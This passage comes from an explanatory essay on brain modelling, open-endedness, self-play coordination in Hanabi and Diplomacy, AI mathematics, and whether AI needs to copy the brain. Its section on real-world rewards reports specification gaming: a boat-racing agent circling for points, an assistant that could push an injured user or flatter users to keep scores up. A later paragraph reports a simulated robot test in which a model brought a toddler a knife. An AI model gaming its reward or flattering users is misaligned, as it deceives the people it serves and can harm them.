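Here CC is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and CC_max is the correlation that a perfect model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. If a model reaches a correlation of 0.39 and a perfect model could reach 0.6, the score is 0.65.

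With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the model's median score on new videos passed 0.65. Models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to reach the same score. Researchers later mapped a cubic millimeter of the MICrONS mouse's cortex. On recordings from that mouse, the shared core raised the median score from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

The model also predicted responses to images unlike any in its training, such as moving dots and patterns of noise. Many visual neurons respond best to edges at a certain angle. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference in the model, the predicted angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. This is impressive because earlier models did poorly on new kinds of images.

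More surprisingly, the readout weights contain some information about anatomy, even though the network was given no anatomical data. From a neuron's 512 weights, Wang and colleagues could tell which of four visual areas it was in with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified its cell type, out of 11, with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing.

These results are strong for a predictive model, but the model is far from a copy of the visual cortex. The square of the normalized correlation is roughly the share of the predictable variation that a model captures, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. The recordings cover only excitatory neurons, at around six or seven images per second, which is too few to show individual spikes. The mice could run on a treadmill, but their heads were fixed and they had no task except watching. Wang and colleagues describe the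 model as covering only parts of the visual system under passive viewing. Its core has no counterparts to the mouse's neurons and synapses, so the model simulates their activity but does not emulate them.

Other researchers already use such models in place of some animal experiments. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* tested more than a million images per neuron, which would be impossible in a living mouse. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions rely heavily on predicted responses. The study used only neurons that the model predicted well and checked the results with other models. These precautions are reasonable, but models can agree because they share an error, just as copies of a Go program can all overlook the same danger.

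It can be hard to tell whether a finding is about the brain or the model. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, researchers used a model of the mouse's visual cortex to find the part of the screen each neuron responds to. The locations tended to be closer to the center of the screen than those from the usual method, which assumes that neurons respond linearly. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the model's design or the model was more realistic than the usual method. When they applied the usual method to the model's predictions, the locations closely matched those it gave for the mouse's recorded responses. Their main findings were the same with either method.

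The best safeguard is to test the model's predictions in the animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* does this through closed-loop validation, in which researchers use the model to design images and then show them to living mice.

### Forecasting the activity of a whole fish brain

The mouse model predicts how neurons respond to something the mouse sees. It is harder to predict what a whole brain will do next from what it has just done. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) created *ZAPBench*, a shared test of this task. They recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish larva for about two hours while it saw nine kinds of visual scene, with its head fixed but its tail free.

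A model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted − recorded|

where N is the number of neurons. If two neurons have activities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the model predicts 0.3 and 0.1, its error is 0.1. Lueckmann and colleagues trained the models on 70% of the recording from each of eight scenes and kept the ninth scene entirely for testing.

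They compared the models with two very simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average. The other looks up how the neuron responded, on average, at the same point in earlier repetitions of the scene. Most of the models did better than both methods overall. But when the models had only 4 seconds of activity, fewer than half of the test runs beat the lookup method at predicting 30 seconds ahead.

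Given 4 minutes of activity, a fairly simple model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as much more elaborate ones. This is odd because neurons in a brain constantly affect each other. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models didn't make good use of information from other neurons. The recording may also be too small to learn from. It has only 7,879 frames, while even the version of MuZero designed to save data trained on 200 million screens of each Atari game.

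The researchers don't know how much better a model could do. Synapses release their chemicals partly at random, and the fish may have sensed things that nobody measured, so even a perfect model would make some errors. A team is mapping the connectome of the same fish, so researchers will be able to test directly whether it improves the forecasts.

Lueckmann and colleagues call prediction a fundamental test of understanding. The test is useful but limited, because the lookup method sometimes beat trained networks even though it contains no account of how a fish's brain works.

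### Stanford's plan for a human brain

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a much larger attempt with people, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. It aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The total would be more than 900 times the length of the recordings used to build the core of the mouse model. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

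The scientists will use two methods that don't require surgery. A powerful MRI scanner locates changes in blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimeter, but these changes lag seconds behind the neurons' activity. Sensors worn on the head can distinguish changes in the brain's magnetic fields thousandths of a second apart, but locate their source less precisely. In the first of ten planned sets of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The scientists will use the two methods one after the other, so the model will have to combine recordings made at different times.

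The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute acknowledges on its project page, *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), that nobody can yet predict in detail how a human brain will respond to a sight, a task or a treatment. The team plans to test its model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data. It also plans to compare the model with simpler methods, which seems especially important after the zebrafish results.

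The term "digital twin" is also used for less ambitious projects. 张 (2026), in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reports that an international team built nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains" from scans of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 regions, and each region represents roughly a billion neurons. The team adjusted each model until its simulated MRI signal resembled the person's signal at rest. The fitted models differed between healthy people and people with dementia, which could be medically useful. But the researchers have yet to test whether a twin can predict how the person's brain will change over time or respond to treatment.

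The Transmitter reports doubts about both the usefulness and the feasibility of the Stanford project. The project's boldest idea is what the team calls the super-resolution hypothesis. The team proposes that a model matching both kinds of recording and the volunteers' behavior could show brain activity in finer detail than either recording method does, perhaps rivaling electrodes inside the brain.

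A model can infer the activity of single neurons from a recording of their total activity only if it has other information to go on. A cubic millimeter of human cortex contains thousands of neurons. If one neuron fires 10 times per second and its neighbor 30, swapping their rates leaves the total unchanged, so a scanner that measures only the total can't detect the swap. A model might still identify which neuron is firing faster if the swap would change activity elsewhere in the brain or the person's behavior. Otherwise it will invent plausible details. Surgeons place electrodes in the brains of some people with epilepsy, and these can record single neurons, so researchers could compare the model's inferences with actual recordings.

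## What changes when a task has no fixed rules or score?

Scientists will choose the tasks that volunteers carry out in Stanford's scanners. Outside the laboratory, the volunteers choose most of their tasks themselves, which is part of what people mean when they call the brain's work open-ended. Unlike a Go player, someone who moves to a foreign city can't know in advance which situations and choices are possible. They may decide to learn the language, start a business or go home, and nobody will score the decision. New acquaintances will also behave differently as they get to know the newcomer.

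AI has made much more progress on some of these difficulties than on others. Mathematics problems vary endlessly, but proofs can be checked exactly, and AI programs have recently done extremely well at mathematics. Some card games have short rules and an exact score, yet programs that learned them by self-play play badly with a human partner.

### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, theorems or new versions of a Go program. An observer studies the series and tries to predict later artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

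Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for an average over chance. The series is novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

So something harder to predict is always on the way. The series is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that seeing more of the series always improves the prediction.

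Suppose someone who has studied the first ten versions of a Go program mispredicts 40% of version 20's moves and 50% of version 30's. The higher error rate on the later version is a sign of novelty. If studying five more versions cuts their error rate on version 20 to 35%, they are also learning.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns that every dot is random and finds nothing new. Switching between unrelated kinds of static always provides something new, but it isn't open-ended either, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn the principles behind them.

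Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players. The artifacts it produces are its successive versions in training. Professionals found its moves surprising and could improve by studying them, but further training produced versions that beat the professionals again.

The definition concerns what a system produces, not how wide a range of tasks it can do, so AlphaGo can meet it even though Go has fixed rules and a fixed goal. Go is finite, so a program that reached perfect play would eventually have nothing new to show, though no human observer is likely to see that happen. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo's intelligence narrow. They argue that this kind of self-play can't by itself discover science that combines ideas from different fields, and that people find AlphaGo's discoveries interesting largely because people invented Go.

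An agent can keep gaining new abilities for longer in a richer environment, but its progress still slows. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and its gains began to level off after about a month.

Language models, by contrast, could do many things, but Hughes and colleagues argued that a model trained on a fixed collection of text can't surprise an observer who has learned everything in that collection. Developers have since also trained many models on the results of the models' own attempts, which weakens the objection.

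### Finding a move and inventing a game

Hassabis makes a similar distinction between two kinds of creativity. Move 37 was a new idea within Go. He thinks true invention would require an AI to come up with a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

Move 37 was easy to judge because the players carried on and AlphaGo won. About a hundred moves later, the stone proved to be in exactly the right place. No such result would show whether a newly invented game is good. A developer could ask one program to write rules and others to learn each game by self-play, then keep the games in which players go on improving for a long time and neither side has a large advantage. Both properties can be measured, but this process might select a game with 40 pages of arbitrary rules that takes a long time to learn because it is tedious. People would have to play a game, probably for years, to find out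 whether it is elegant and worth studying.

Self-play improves a program using the results of games it plays against itself, so it can't directly train an AI to invent a great game. That doesn't show that an AI can't invent one.

### Why a program can learn Go alone

Self-play suits Go partly because one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two laboratories, working separately, each find a perfect strategy for such a game. Let V be the best average result that the first player can guarantee. If the first laboratory's program moves first, it averages at least V, whatever its opponent does. The second laboratory's program holds any first player to an average of at most V. The result between them must therefore average exactly V, so neither program does worse for having trained without the other.

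In rock, paper, scissors, the perfect strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Against someone who always plays rock, it wins, loses and draws equally often. It also breaks even on average against every other opponent, including one who knows the strategy.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory. Real programs only approach perfect play, which is why KataGo can lose to the ring attack. But someone had to search for that weakness, whereas a program that learned to cooperate by self-play can fail with the first ordinary partner it hasn't trained with.

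In a simple game, two partners each choose a red or a blue signal without consulting each other. Both score 1 if the signals match and 0 if they don't. A program that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on one color and scores 1 every time. A program from another laboratory may settle on the other color. If each color is equally likely, programs trained separately will average 0.5 when paired, the same as if they chose at random. More self-play can't help, because each program already has a perfect score in training.

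*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with ten levers, where strangers match only one time in ten, and then reduces the reward for one lever to 0.9. Agents trained by self-play avoid that lever, because any of the other nine gives a reward of 1 when both copies pull it. But two strangers who each pick one of those nine will average only 1/9, or about 0.11. They would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

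Hu and colleagues' other-play method leads programs to this answer. During training, it randomly relabels equivalent options, so two copies of a program can't rely on a shared convention for choosing among them. Pulling one of the nine levers therefore scores 0.11 on average, even in training, while pulling the odd one still scores 0.9.

People usually rely on shared customs, experiences and language as well as the structure of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program that had to develop its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. Unlimited computing power would not change this, because nothing in the rules favors English over other languages.

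### Hanabi: a game with a partner

Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a partner a hint about the color or number of some cards. The players score up to 25 points by building five stacks in order, and the game ends early if they make three mistakes.

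Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings, but separately trained programs develop different ones. Hu and colleagues found one program that used a color hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while the partner, from another training run, treated the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

Researchers trained 12 programs with each of four methods. They compared how each program scored with its training partner and with the other 11 trained with the same method.

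| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The training scores are almost identical, so they don't show the difference. Other-play works here by shuffling the color names, which don't affect the game.

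Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. Mistakes ended 85% of the games with the self-play program early, compared with 45% for the other. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with programs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, so its success with similar partners evidently did not carry over to people.

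The test was small, and the players were not experts. People also have trouble coordinating with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested players with more than 500 hours of experience alongside unknown partners. Two programs trained with data from human games outscored these experts overall, though the experts did better when paired with one another. The programs and the experts had both learned conventions from people, and the experts' conventions were most useful with partners who shared them.

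By 2025 the best programs averaged 24.61 points when playing with copies of themselves. But in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still called play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, an unsolved problem. They trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 games from one website so that other researchers could test programs cheaply. In a sample of 1,858 two-player games from that website, people averaged 23.37 points with each other, partly because they used a shared set of conventions.

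### Diplomacy: allies who may turn on you

Diplomacy adds rivalry to cooperation. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. A player often needs someone else's army to support an attack, and the support counts only if it matches that attack exactly. Each such attack resembles the two-signal game, but with many more signals. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from earlier moves.

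Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA, a Diplomacy program, entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, but DORA became better than top human players at a two-player version of the game. Over 26 games it averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, however, DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games. An equally good player would score one-seventh, or 14.3%. A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Each program did badly in a group that played the other's way. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs also did badly, scoring 3.2% and 7.5% when one copy of each played against six of the other.

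These opponents were programs that imitated people. For the 2022 study, the researchers organized a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two versions of a new program, Diplodocus, had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Diplodocus learned by self-play too, but with a penalty for moving too far from human play. For each player, the program tries to maximize

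u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

where π is a list of move probabilities and u(π) is the score they should bring. The list τ gives the probabilities that a network trained on human games predicts, D measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For this formula, the best probability for a move is proportional to its probability in τ times e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's value.

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. If λ is 1, the program chooses B about 22% of the time and plays much like a person. If λ is 0.1, it chooses B 40% of the time, and if λ is 0.02, 97%. Diplodocus uses larger values of λ to predict other players' moves than to choose its own, so it can play better than people while still predicting that they will play like people.

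In both Hanabi and Diplomacy, the missing information was about the other players. Other-play recovers some of it from the game's structure, but data about people supplied much more. Diplodocus couldn't have worked out from the rules alone which of many workable ways to cooperate its human rivals would use. Those rivals may also change their habits after playing it a few times, so even a good model of them can become outdated.

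### When a checker replaces the rules

Other tasks have no fixed list of situations but do have a reliable way to check an answer. Mathematics is the clearest case. There is no limit to the statements someone might try to prove, and a proof can introduce new ideas. But if the mathematician writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

Hassabis calls DeepMind's AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search methods. A partly finished proof takes the place of a Go position, a step of reasoning takes the place of a move, and the program wins when a proof checker accepts the complete proof. It has no opponent, so this is not strictly self-play, but the program still learns from a vast number of its own attempts.

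According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), AlphaProof also started with human work, about 100,000 formal proofs, and then generated 100 million more by working with the checker. AlphaProof and another DeepMind program together formed the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Programming has a similar check, because a computer can run the code. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that sets its own exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. For example, the program might sort a list and return the second number, so that 5, 2, 9 gives 5. The system keeps the exercise only if the program runs, is safe and always gives the same result. The model can then practice predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that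 gives a certain output, or working out the program from several examples of inputs and outputs.

The "zero" refers to the exercises, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Running the code shows only that an answer is right, not that the exercise was worth doing. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system may produce obscure theorems that nobody needs.

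### AI proves the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, AI solved problems that mathematicians had chosen long before for their importance. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI announced a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results fully in Lean. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

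On the same day, November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks, one of which covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error (Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

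In an account partly reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had seen two ideas combine well in a much simpler problem and guided Claude toward a similar situation in number theory. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Quanta Magazine described months of repeated expert guidance and contrasted this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So AI sometimes needs an expert to point it in the right direction, but often it doesn't.

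Alpöge describes how he and Claude found the proof, but the published passages don't explain how Anthropic trained the model. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but not evidence that self-play was the reason. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That is plausible given the year's results, but there is not yet a definite test for an explanation of a brain.

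Even in mathematics, people have to specify what a proof checker should verify. Experts had to make sure that Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it, which they could do because the statement is short and precise. Nobody could write an equally precise statement of what would make a copy of a brain faithful, let alone of what would make a life go well.

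A checked proof can also leave people without an explanation. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end when it appeared. A version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long. Rubinstein posted a check of a shortened proof within days and has begun a guide for human readers with the help of AI, so an explanation may follow fairly soon.

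### Can programs learn from real consequences?

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think that similar learning will extend to tasks without an exact checker. In their 2025 essay, they argue that AI has relied too much on human data. An expert who rates an AI's suggestions before anyone tries them will mark down a good idea they don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from what happens when someone acts on its suggestions. For example, someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes, which is better evidence than a judge's opinion of the recipe.

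They call such signals grounded rewards and think the world is full of them. Exam results could help train a tutor, and measurements of strength could guide a search for new materials. For a vague goal such as getting fitter, a neural network could combine a person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one score. The person would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the score to match.

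Silver and Sutton admit that the programs that mastered games did not go on to solve open-ended problems with seemingly ill-defined rewards. They expect the next programs to succeed because language models already have broad knowledge and can now use computers to act in the world. This is reasonable, since those models make far fewer useless attempts than a program that starts from random moves. But Silver and Sutton's main evidence of superhuman potential comes from games and mathematics, where the reward is exact and arrives quickly.

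Real-world rewards often arrive slowly. Suppose a health assistant has to wait a month to learn whether its advice worked. With one user, it would need about 400,000 years to collect as many results as AlphaGo Zero got from 4.9 million games in three days, but with a million users it would need only five months. Companies with many customers can overcome much of the delay this way. An AI learning how to reduce global warming can't, because there is only one atmosphere to measure and the effects take years to appear.

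The signals are also only partial evidence of whether the advice worked. A user's resting heart rate may fall because of the assistant's advice, a new medicine or the end of a stressful job. Go doesn't have this problem, since only the players' moves affect the result. Researchers can separate the causes by giving different advice to randomly chosen groups, but this takes more time and isn't possible for every decision.

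Finally, a program may find a way to raise its score without doing what people wanted, which is called specification gaming. In a 2016 example, a program learning a boat-racing video game went round in circles hitting the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. In the fitness example, an assistant rewarded for steps might push an injured user to keep walking. Hughes and colleagues list specification gaming among the risks of open-ended AI, and say these systems may also be hard to steer because they are unpredictable by design.

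Silver and Sutton answer that feedback from users can correct the reward. That would probably work for the injured walker, who would complain. It would work less well if the harm took years to appear or if the assistant learned that flattery keeps users satisfied. A Go program can't win through flattery, because the players' satisfaction doesn't affect the count of stones and territory.

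## Can AI match the brain's abilities without copying it?

People often conclude that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so hard to explain or copy. By human-level AI they usually mean a machine that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument assumes both that explaining or copying a brain is far harder than mastering Go and that nobody can build human-level AI without first explaining or copying a brain.

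The evidence for the first premise is strong, since researchers lack complete measurements of even a worm's nervous system. The evidence for the second is much weaker. AI Impacts notes that Allen and Greaves treated building an equivalent of the brain from scratch as a separate route. They assumed, however, that this route would also depend on a scientific understanding of human thought.

### Airplanes and birds

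People who think AI can match the brain without copying it often point out that airplanes fly without flapping their wings. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. Birds' twisting wingtips gave them an idea for keeping the machine level. But they chose their wing shapes by testing small models in a wind tunnel, and they didn't have to explain a bird's muscles or nerves first.

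The comparison between aircraft and birds shows that engineers can match an animal's ability without copying the animal, but it is less useful for judging how many abilities they can match. Flight is a single ability, and anyone can see whether a machine has it. An airliner is far faster than any bird, but it can't land on a branch, find its own fuel or heal a damaged wing. Human-level AI would need a very wide range of abilities. Engineers can't design each one separately, so they need a general method that produces many at once.

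### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that such methods exist and that researchers had repeatedly resisted them. Computer scientists first tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress slowed, and simpler methods that used far more computing overtook those programs.

Sutton's examples come from 70 years of AI research. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied on human knowledge even less.

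Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which sounds much like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. But he drew the opposite conclusion from that complexity, that researchers should stop trying to write down what minds contain and instead build programs that can discover it.

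Sutton's essay describes a historical pattern, so it can't show that the pattern will continue. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception, because DeepMind built knowledge of geometry into the network and trained it on decades of laboratory measurements. Search and learning also need a target, such as a score to raise or a collection of examples to match. Still, the best support for Sutton's argument came after he wrote the essay, when language models became widely useful.

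### How language models became so capable

A language model first learns to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training reduces

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 with natural logarithms. At 0.9, it is 0.11.

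Because the text covers so many subjects, this simple objective rewards many abilities that nobody has to list in advance. Knowing geography helps the model finish that sentence, and being able to add helps it finish a bill. Being able to solve a physics problem helps it predict the last line of the worked solution.

Developers then use reinforcement learning. A model might try a math problem 16 times and get the right answer in four attempts. Training makes the steps in those four attempts more likely and the steps in the other 12 less likely. With a reliable way to check answers, the model can improve beyond the human examples it started from, much as AlphaGo did.

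OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits the model's abilities to research and investment in predictive training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). The model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must learn how unfamiliar games work by playing them. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived.

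Whether or not Brockman is right, engineers reached this point without having a theory of the brain or copying it. They did depend on human brains to write most of the text, but using that text is very different from understanding how neurons produced it.

### What brains contributed and still do better

Neuroscience did contribute some important ideas. Artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Convolutional networks, the kind in AlphaGo Zero, were partly inspired by the visual cortex, where many neurons respond to small patches of a scene. In their 2017 review, Hassabis and his colleagues also trace reinforcement learning to research on how animals learn from rewards.

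These are broad principles, and engineers could use them without a connectome or an explanation of how any whole brain works. Sutton notes that modern vision networks kept little more than convolution and a few related ideas. Neuroscience may supply other ideas, and brains still have two advantages that make them worth studying for more.

Brains learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 250,000 times as many. The comparison overstates the brain's advantage a little, because a child also learns from sight, sound and touch, starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and knows far fewer facts and languages.

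The brain's other advantage is that it uses less energy. It runs on about 20 watts, so it uses around 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, can draw 700 watts, and at that rate would use the same amount of energy in seven months. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would use it in about three minutes. However, millions of people can use a model once it has been trained, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

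Neither advantage shows that human-level AI requires copying the brain. Companies can pay for more electricity, and they have had enough text to train their models. Data efficiency matters more where examples are scarce, as in controlling robots. The internet contains far more writing than records of how it feels to pick up a cup.

### Easy questions, office work and robots

Success at mathematics doesn't show that AI can do what people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

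The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often it would answer all four questions correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

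C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from c. With five correct answers, this is 5/15, so a single mistake cuts the score for that question to one-third.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions every time. Giving it four tries at each question raised its score by just 0.1 points. If its mistakes were random, with a separate 2.2% chance of getting each answer wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time.

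People scored 90.8% on the first question of each group, below the best models' scores on a single try. The models' lead is more impressive than it looks because the researchers kept only groups whose first question at least three of four people had solved, and chose questions that earlier AI models got wrong. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row right.

Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for the models. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. One would expect these differences from machines that gained their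 abilities differently from people.

Questions with short answers also leave out most of what people do at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. The research organization Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In October the best models averaged 65%.

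By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. All these tasks come from one small organization, but they show that a model can do most of a job well without being good enough to replace the person doing it.

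AI has improved especially quickly at physical tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The models could keep only the notes and code they had written during practice, so the process was more like reading one's own instructions than gradually acquiring a skill.

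The evaluation company Playground tracks five robot benchmarks. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed for robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, which painted a convincing picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries. But most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

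AI systems can make strange mistakes. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated test in which a language model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly when told to hold the handles. In the same test, general models followed instructions better than a specialized robot model but were worse at actions such as opening doors and pouring.

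An AI model may know a rule and still not recognize when it applies, sometimes with dangerous results. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in response to the written descriptions. When controlling the robot, however, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were designed to expose failures, so this is not how often it would happen in a home.

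These tests cover simple questions, professional work and handling objects. They don't measure whether a machine can learn a job over several years, keep a friend's trust or decide which problems are worth solving. Those abilities are harder to test because they take a long time to observe and have no agreed score. The results are therefore strong evidence that engineers can match many human abilities without copying a brain, but not that they have matched all of them.

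### Is human-like AI mathematically out of reach?

Some researchers think the remaining gap can never close in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows impractically fast as situations get more complicated.

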